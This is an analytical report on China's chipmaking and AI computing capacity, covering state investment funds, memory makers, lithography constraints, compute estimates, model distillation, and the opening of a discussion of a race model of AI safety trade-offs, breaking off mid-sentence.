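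### Rival cities and the collapse of HSMC

A mayor gains from having a chip factory in his city, whether or not the country needs another one. In 2014 a new budget law limited the subsidies local governments could give, but local officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they turned to investment funds. Cheng found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that places that had relied more on subsidies shifted more toward these funds. Subsidies 1% higher before the law were associated with 0.38% more government venture investments after it.

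Three cities started memory-chip companies in 2016: YMTC in Wuhan, CXMT in Hefei and Fujian Jinhua in Jinjiang. YMTC and CXMT succeeded, but Fujian Jinhua stalled in 2018, when the US government accused it of using stolen American designs and cut off its equipment supply. By autumn 2020, six chip projects in five provinces, each with a budget above 10 billion yuan, had stopped work, and the national planning agency publicly criticised companies that had entered the business with no experience, technology or skilled staff.

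The best-known failure was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). In 2017 its founders, who had no background in chips, promised a factory costing 128 billion yuan that would make 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips. A district government in Wuhan put in 200 million yuan for a tenth of the shares. The company hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, who later described the experience as a nightmare. In December 2019 it held a ceremony to welcome a lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML, and a month later it pledged the unused machine to a bank for a loan of 580 million yuan. The money ran out in 2020, the district took the company over, and the remaining staff had to leave early the next year. HSMC never made a commercial chip. The national Big Fund had never invested in it, so only the local screening failed.

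### Unigroup's debts and the fund's managers

Tsinghua Unigroup, an offshoot of a Beijing university, failed in a different way. It owned real businesses, including a controlling stake in YMTC, but had borrowed heavily to buy them. In 2015 it offered $23 billion for Micron, the American memory maker. In November 2020 it failed to repay a bond of 1.3 billion yuan, and its liabilities turned out to be about 200 billion. After a court-supervised reorganisation, a group of investors took it over in 2022 for 60 billion yuan. YMTC kept producing throughout and the factories stayed open, but the soft budget did not extend to the old shareholders, who lost their company.

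In July 2022, corruption investigators detained Ding Wenwu, who headed the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, who had run the firm that managed its investments. They also pursued Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, and in 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and related crimes. These cases show that some of the money was misused but not how much, and the amounts in court were small compared with the fund. The government responded with a third, larger round of funding under closer control by the finance ministry.

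### Memory makers and toolmakers

State funding has succeeded most clearly in memory chips. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. Its two plants in Wuhan process about 200,000 wafers a month, and three more of 100,000 each are on the way, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). CXMT makes DRAM, the fast working memory of computers and phones. It grew from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to about 290,000 at the end of 2025.

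CXMT joined the Shanghai stock market in July 2026. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reports that the company earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of the year, after a loss of 2.3 billion a year earlier. That profit equals more than three-quarters of the Big Fund's first round. AI data centres had driven memory prices up sharply, and prices can fall again, but CXMT could profit only because its owners had first funded nearly a decade of losses and learning.

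CXMT's memory chips are behind the frontier. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's newest phones and found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory in others. The CXMT chips were about as dense as chips other makers introduced around 2020, a generation behind the Samsung ones. East Germany's memory chips were a similar number of years behind, but CXMT sells to the world's largest electronics industry, so it can make enough chips to spread its fixed costs and raise its yield.

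Chinese toolmakers have also grown quickly. Naura, the largest, doubled its revenue to almost 30 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024 by selling machines that deposit and etch layers on wafers. MERICS, a German research institute on China, noted that a previously unknown state-backed company linked to Huawei showed 13 types of equipment at a trade fair in March 2025. Lithography was the weak point. For years China's one maker of lithography machines had none that could print an advanced chip. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that by July 2026 factories had started producing a Chinese immersion machine, though only for limited commercial use.

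### Why extreme ultraviolet light matters

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be. Engineers describe their spacing by the pitch, the distance from one line to the next:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their minimum pitch is 71 nanometres in theory and about 80 in practice. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so they can print a pitch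 of 26 nanometres in one exposure.

EUV light is hard to make and use. As ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains, a laser strikes a droplet of tin, creating a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so only about 2% is left after eleven. The source must be powerful, or the machine exposes too few wafers an hour to pay for itself. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) dates EUV's commercial viability to 2018, when reliable light sources passed 125 watts. It puts the price of a current EUV machine above 300 million euros, compared with about 50 million for an immersion machine.

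ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the United States pressed the Dutch government to withhold the export licence, and the machine never arrived.

### Printing the same layer several times

Chipmakers without EUV can still get below 80 nanometres by multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarser steps. In the self-aligned kind, engineers

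1. print lines at a wide pitch, say 128 nanometres;
2. coat the sides of every line with a thin film;
3. remove the original lines, which leaves the films standing as two thin lines for every old one, at a pitch of 64 nanometres;
4. repeat the coating and removal to reach 32 nanometres;
5. use further exposures to cut the lines to length.

The first three steps plus one round of cutting make up double patterning, which reaches about 40 nanometres. All five steps make up quadruple patterning. Every round adds deposition, etching and cleaning, and each operation can ruin some chips. If 40 extra operations each ruined 1% of the chips, about a third would be lost. The cuts must also be precisely aligned, which SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Ahmad and Wagner, calls critical. It notes that ASML's best immersion machine aligns layers more accurately than the main EUV model ASML shipped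 in 2021. Export controls keep the best immersion machines, as well as EUV machines, out of China.

Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* cites Intel as a warning, because the company relied on heavy multi-patterning for its 10-nanometre chips and delivered them in volume about three years late. But a piece on SemiWiki, an industry site, argues that double patterning with ordinary immersion machines costs much less than one EUV exposure and uses half the energy. If that is right, SMIC is at a disadvantage mainly in the few layers with the finest patterns, where double patterning is not enough.

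### How far SMIC has got

SMIC's newest process, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor at the end of 2025. Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in its finest layer of wiring, which requires quadruple patterning, and 38 and 40 nanometres in the next two, which double patterning can just achieve. N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV.

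| SMIC process | First shipped | Comparable TSMC process | Shipped | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 2023 | N7 | 2018 | 5 |
| N+3 | 2025 | N6 | 2020 | 5 |
| N+4 (projected) | about 2028 | N5 | 2020 | about 8 |

The last row combines Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of what N+4 could achieve with Epoch AI's expectation that a Huawei AI chip due in late 2028 will probably use N+4. Ahmad and Wagner think each planned step is plausible by itself, but that the steps together make N+4 harder than N+3 was. The gap between SMIC and TSMC has stayed steady for several years, but without EUV SMIC will probably fall further behind.

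Density also makes the result look better than it is. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does about five times as much per watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing. Huawei plans to recover density by stacking layers of logic, and projects 295 million transistors per square millimetre of chip by 2031. Counted the same way, an AMD chip due in 2026 has 460 million.

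### Wafers, yields and stacked memory in late 2026

Nobody outside the industry knows how many advanced wafers China makes. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that sources for the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put output below 20,000 in February 2026. The sources also described a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, though the 2030 target looks aspirational. Some of the difference between the estimates arises because SemiAnalysis measured capacity and Nikkei's sources described output, and the two may not count the same processes.

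Part of the increase will come from Hua Hong, the company that Project 909 created. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong can now make 7-nanometre chips and expects to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong's group because the government told it to. A private company would hardly license its best methods to a rival, so state direction did speed up progress in this case.

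Reports of yield are even rarer. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* repeats a 2025 Korean press forecast that SMIC's next process, presumably N+3, would have a yield of about 30% and prices 50% above TSMC's. The forecast came from unnamed sources before production began. SMIC's accounts offer indirect support. Its gross margin fell from about 21% to less than 14% in the year to early 2024, when it was making its first 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. Managers blamed the cost of new equipment, while the analyst Richard Windsor, quoted in Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker*, blamed multi-patterning.

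Chip size matters as much as the process. If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip uses two of about 400. Assuming, for illustration, 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield would be 26% for the larger pieces and 45% for the smaller ones. A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller pieces, so at that yield it provides enough for about 31 AI chips. Even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for more than 7 million AI chips a year, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026. Phones use many of the wafers, but something else must be limiting AI chip production.

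High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data through thousands of tiny wires. One bad layer can spoil a stack. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has to replace it. Epoch AI expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, while Borecraft reports a goal of 60,000 for 2026.

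CXMT planned to launch HBM3, the memory generation that Nvidia's chips used in 2022, in the first half of 2026, but it missed that date. It had placed no orders for mass production by the spring, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In August, Notebookcheck reported that CXMT had begun trial production of the next version, HBM3E. Trial production usually has a negligible yield, and CXMT is still about two generations behind its Korean rivals.

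### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, using parts from older ASML systems. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to TrendForce (2025), the government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Asia Times reports that former ASML engineers work on the project and that Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country, which together have thousands of engineers.

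China's EUV project is the closest thing in its chipmaking to the Soviet atomic project, and people involved compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Chinese and Soviet projects share some advantages, including a single coordinator, a design known to work, and help from people who built the original. But unlike a bomb, which had to work only once, an EUV machine has to expose wafers almost nonstop for years, and China would need dozens of them. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006 and took another twelve years to reach volume production.

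Sceptics point to the light source. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt source with 90% Chinese parts. That is about an eighth of the power that made EUV viable in 2018. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One, the Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that the announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon, thinks state-funded teams need to show results. The start-up's source may be well behind the one in Shenzhen, whose power nobody has published.

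The official target of 2028 would mean a lag of 10 years from 2018. The insiders' date of 2030 would mean 12 years, and the sceptics' date of 2036 or later would mean at least 18. Epoch AI also expects nothing useful before 2030.

### Did the subsidies raise productivity?

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) compares the estimated productivity of companies on China's stock markets from 2007 to 2018 with the direct subsidies they received. Branstetter and his colleagues report in a VoxChina summary that the money tended to go to less productive companies, and that recipients later improved more slowly. Subsidies labelled for research or new equipment had no significant positive effect either. The clearest gain was slightly higher employment, at least for a time.

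Such a correlation cannot prove that subsidies did harm, because officials may have helped companies that were already in decline. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) deals with part of this problem by comparing changes in companies whose annual reports mentioned the government's 2015 industrial plan with changes in other companies. The companies in the plan got more innovation subsidies, but there was little sign that they became more productive, did more research or filed more patents.

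Neither study settles the question for chips. Both cover listed companies in many industries and stop in 2018, before YMTC and CXMT, which were both unlisted, had significant sales. Direct subsidies also exclude the Big Fund's share purchases. A government may accept low productivity in order to make chips without American consent. Still, the average subsidy did not generate enough output to cover its cost, so CXMT's success should not be treated as typical of the whole programme.

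### Did export controls slow China or spur it?

Washington tightened its export controls in stages: EUV machines from 2018, Huawei's access to TSMC in 2020, advanced chips and the tools to make them in October 2022, and HBM in December 2024. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that these controls set off a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency. The best evidence is that customers turned to Chinese suppliers. Until 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and had little reason to risk using SMIC for its phone chips. Now it has to buy from SMIC, and Chinese chipmakers have to try local toolmakers' equipment. Subsidies could not guarantee such orders. The embargo on the Soviet bloc protected East Germany's chip industry in the same way, though its market was far smaller.

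China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the export controls, with the Big Fund in 2014 and its predecessors long before that. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against inferring the effect of controls from a few striking anecdotes. China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without such controls, so they are not necessarily the cause of its rapid growth in chip tools.

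SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that the controls had slowed China, leaving a gap of about five years in advanced processors, but that Chinese companies were widely evading them and thriving. Both can be true because the controls work better on some products than on others. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* criticizes the policy but says restrictions on chipmaking equipment may work. Nobody has smuggled an EUV machine, which weighs 180 tons, into China. SMIC would almost certainly have bought EUV machines if it could, and would not now need quadruple patterning. Controls on more ordinary tools came late and had gaps, which gave CXMT time to buy much of what it needed. The controls have probably set China back several years in logic chips, but they have also created customers for Chinese toolmakers. That benefit could outweigh the delay only if Chinese EUV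 machines reach the factories, and even insiders do not expect one to produce chips before 2030.

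## China's computing capacity for AI

Chinese companies have obtained many AI chips without an EUV machine. Chinese factories made some of the chips, and the companies bought others abroad, got them through smugglers or rented them in other countries. The government publishes a running total of "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning the capacity of machines built for AI. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives the industry ministry's total as 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives 2,592 exaflops at the end of September.

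The ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That requires growth of only about 37% a year, and the total grew by 146% in the year to September, so planners may expect to beat the target. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so China has roughly kept pace. If everyone else continued at that rate and China only met its target, its share of the world total would shrink every year.

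### What the official figure counts

Exaflops figures are hard to interpret without knowing the length of the numbers used in the arithmetic. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the official total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The total for June 2026 is 177% above that figure, so it evidently belongs to the same series. American estimates mostly use another unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. An H100 performs about 1 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and 2 on 8-bit ones. September's 2,592 exaflops therefore match the 16-bit speed of about 2.6 million H100s, while dividing by the 8-bit speed would give half as many. Older Chinese targets used 32-bit arithmetic, on which AI chips are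 far slower. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, cites a national goal of 300 exaflops for 2025 in this arithmetic.

The two counts also cover different machines. The official total covers capacity inside China, whether used or idle. Epoch AI's ownership figures cover the leading chips sold to Chinese customers, but exclude smuggled chips and machines rented abroad. Both measure peak speed, which is higher than any program achieves.

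China's official figures for computing capacity have also exceeded outside forecasts. Tao reports that the market research company IDC expected 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. By September 2026, the official figure had nearly reached the 2028 forecast. China might have built capacity extraordinarily quickly, or officials might have started counting more machines.

### How many chips, and who has them

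The most detailed independent count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026. It adds up the chips by the way Chinese users got them:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
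| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's 20 million. A second ChinaTalk writer, who separately estimated the compute that Chinese models would need, also arrived at about 2.8 million. Official figures are fairly close too. A government speech cited by a ChinaTalk reader gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s, and ChinaTalk's first three rows, which cover the chips inside China, come to 1.8 million.

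Epoch AI's estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute seem to conflict. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. *Geopolitics of AI* says that since 2022 about 10% has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, while the 10% figure, which is based on customs records and Chinese production, probably includes many of them. Chinese users also have weaker chips, so China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. The same report says that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

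Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's computing capacity to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. In December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million. The later date explains some of the difference, but if Nanos and colleagues are right, ChinaTalk's total is probably too low.

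Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to separate smuggling from renting. The nominally Singaporean company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Renting is generally legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. However, when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

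Chinese users could quickly lose part of that half. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on 19 November 2026. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks there have paused loans for related projects.

Private and state companies own China's AI compute, mostly at separate sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that its "China" category does not mean government ownership. Xinhua counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, but few are large by American standards. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the sixty or so largest in the world, including those under construction.

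Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest, and builders demolished villages to make room for it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), working mainly from satellite images, expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028 (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

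### East Data, West Compute

China has been trying since 2022 to organise its data centres nationally. Under the East Data, West Compute programme, companies were to move computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to the west, where land is cheap and electricity plentiful. By 2023 the country had 633 large data centres and 60 centres for AI, according to Hanso, and it now has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. However, ServerNews reports that some of the data centres are idle and that operators have struggled to sell their capacity.

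China has idle AI machines despite a shortage of AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for customers at home. Machines can sit idle during a shortage because an AI company that needs 10,000 linked chips gets little help from ten sites with 1,000 each, particularly if the sites bought different makes. Local officials also had the same reasons to want data centres as chip factories, and a data centre counts as investment whether or not anyone rents it.

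### The network plan of June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was drafting a plan for AI data centres, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. The state would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years and join the country's scattered computing sites into one network by 2028. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, would lead the work, and two state telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the sites. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips.

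At Horinger's cost per unit of compute, $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, twice the total ChinaTalk found in China. Better chips would provide more compute for the same money. But the $295 billion comes to only $59 billion a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts the industry's annual investment at nearly $1 trillion.

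China may run short of chips before it runs short of money. Four-fifths of 3.7 million H100-equivalents is about 3 million, more than three times what Chinese chip companies had supplied by the spring of 2026. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, James (2026) doubts that they can make enough by 2028. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that they now supply more than half of the Chinese market. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, by far the largest of these companies, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

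Official announcements since June match parts of the draft. In September the industry ministry published its own five-year plan, which includes the target of 9,800 exaflops and projects 3.7 trillion yuan ($532 billion) for information infrastructure of all kinds by 2030. The plan also calls for more sites with 10,000 AI chips and some with 100,000 or more. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported that the ministry could now monitor computing power nationwide and that China Mobile was building gigawatt-scale sites.

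A national network would mainly help customers find and rent spare machines, wherever they are, rather than combine them into one computer. The chips in a training run exchange results many times a second, and a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through glass fibre and back, thousands of times longer than it takes inside a building. Engineers can split training between distant sites, but this makes it less efficient. The 100,000-chip sites therefore matter more than the network for training a single large model.

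### When pooling would be enough

A state with less compute than its rival could still equip the largest single project. Let R be the state's total compute divided by the rival's total, f the share of its own total that the state pools, and g the share of the rival's total that the rival's largest laboratory uses. The state's project then matches that laboratory if

R × f ≥ g

Suppose R is 0.15 and g is 0.25. If the state puts all its compute into one project (f = 1), it has 0.15 against the laboratory's 0.25. It would need to pool 167% of its compute to match the laboratory, so concentration alone can't close the gap. The same is true in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, where China has 10% of the world's compute and American companies have 70%, which makes R 0.14. The leading American company has 20%, which makes g 0.29.

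The real g is lower. OpenAI probably had more compute than any other American laboratory at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The United States had about 14.4 million, or 72% of the world's 20 million, so g, the leading laboratory's share of national compute, was about 0.12. American cloud companies rent most of their machines to other customers or use them for their own products.

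| What counts as Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | R | Share to pool to match OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1.0 million | 0.07 | 174% (impossible) |
| All chips inside China | 1.8 million | 0.13 | 96% |
| Chips inside China and rented abroad | 2.8 million | 0.19 | 62% |
| Top of ChinaTalk's range | 4.8 million | 0.33 | 36% |

The Chinese government cannot requisition machines that foreign companies own in Malaysia, so the second row is the most realistic. On that estimate, the state would have had to take practically every AI chip in the country, leaving almost none for search engines, shopping apps, factories or the army.

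That may overstate what the state would need. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. A government that cared only about developing a model would not need to do that, so about 48% of the chips in China would have been enough to match the rest of OpenAI's compute. This is the strongest numerical argument for fearing a Chinese project that pools the country's chips, and it doesn't look absurd.

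It assumes, though, that a mix of Huawei, Nvidia and smuggled chips at dozens of sites would work as well as OpenAI's large clusters, and ChinaTalk calls the real performance of Huawei's chips an open question. The required share is also rising. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so again in 2026 while China's total grew 2.5-fold, every percentage in the table would rise 1.6-fold, taking the 48% to 77% and the 96% past 150%. Washington could also pool compute, as officials consider doing in the scenario.

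Official plans suggest that China will not pool its computing capacity. A vice-president of the government research centre that helped organise the conference Xinhua covered expects inference, or running finished models for users, to take up 85% of Chinese AI compute in 2030. That would leave 15% for all companies' training combined.

R may depend more on trade than on any of these plans. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if Washington allowed their sale to China in 2026, would exceed what Chinese factories could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the sale would have raised China's compute from the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s to 4.8 million and cut the share China would need to pool to 36%. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November.

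The same Council on Foreign Relations paper claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, which put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output. A hundredfold increase from there would be four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

The 2025 LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argued that China could well overtake the United States in compute after 2030, because by then China might have working EUV machines and American data centres might be short of electricity. The electricity argument is plausible, and Anthropic also acknowledges energy as one of China's strengths. The EUV date is at the optimistic end of what the people working on the machine expect.

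### The companies that build the models

Private companies build nearly all of the leading Chinese models, though no company in China could refuse a firm order from the Party. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance and the games company Tencent have their own. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models, is a start-up, and Z.ai, maker of the GLM models, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing. City governments' investment funds hold shares in some of the start-ups, state bodies buy their products, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models.

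None of this amounts to a merged project, and the companies' trouble finding chips is good evidence against one. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". It has been adapting its software to Huawei's chips instead, which gives Huawei a demanding customer. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028, partly because of pressure to build an all-Chinese industry. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, mentions a reported plan for DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. That would be a large step towards concentration, though within a single company.

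Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from an offshoot of an online drinks retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, one of China's best AI companies was getting its chips through intermediaries that a national project would not need.

Chinese AI companies also have less money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies can therefore pay for far more compute out of sales and investment, while Chinese companies compete with each other for the same chips and domestic customers. China could end that competition by decree to create a national champion, but it would lose the kind of rivalry that helped its supercomputer builders.

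Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead as "at least several months". In October Epoch AI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the best model whose parameters anyone could download, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on a set of cybersecurity tests. Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, so the lag for those may be shorter. The lag may also differ for skills other than cybersecurity.

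A compute gap alone would have produced a longer lag. Suppose a Chinese company had an eighth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had that much around the middle of 2024, about a year and a half earlier. Chinese engineers have evidently made up some of the difference. They are good at getting more out of few chips, and laboratories in both countries learn from published research. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats that as a claim that needs checking. Chinese companies can also train abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on American chips they could not import. ChinaTalk doubted that rented machines abroad suit large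 training runs, citing their distance from China, but the chips in such a run need to be near each other, not near the engineers.

### Distillation

Distillation is today's counterpart to cloning an IBM mainframe, but it doesn't require a factory. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers (with worked solutions where available), and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets clean examples of good answers without seeing the stronger model's weights or training data. Producing those examples independently would have taken costly experiments and paid experts.

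AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run, but distilling a competitor's models is contested. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' outputs in bulk, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The White House has published a memorandum on it, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distilling American models a "back door" for Chinese laboratories, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

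When *Nature* published the paper on its R1 model in 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it had collected contained some. That is possible, because AI-written text is common on the web, and it would be hard to disprove from outside. Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, which suggests the law is currently unclear. Anthropic's charges may well be accurate, but it doesn't estimate how many months of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying.

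A company that distills a model has to wait until the maker offers it to customers, just as the Soviet engineers who copied IBM had to wait for the original. Distillation may take months where the Soviet copying took years, but American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Distillation can therefore keep a company close behind the leaders, but a company that relied on it alone would never overtake them.

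Distillation still requires chips, both to train the copy and to run it. The developer must train a model large enough to learn from the stronger model's answers, and Anthropic notes that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute. If two countries had equally good models and one had an eighth of the other's compute, it could answer about an eighth as many questions. That disadvantage matters more as AI does more of the research, because the country with more chips can put more copies to work on the next model. A country that had closed most of the gap through distillation might then fall further behind again.

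## Whether a state would skip safety work, and what it would gain

A project with fewer chips than its rival might still hope to gain time by doing less safety work. The gain depends on how much that work slows development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the risk that a careless project wins, and its conclusions depend heavily on this slowdown.

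### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first, where

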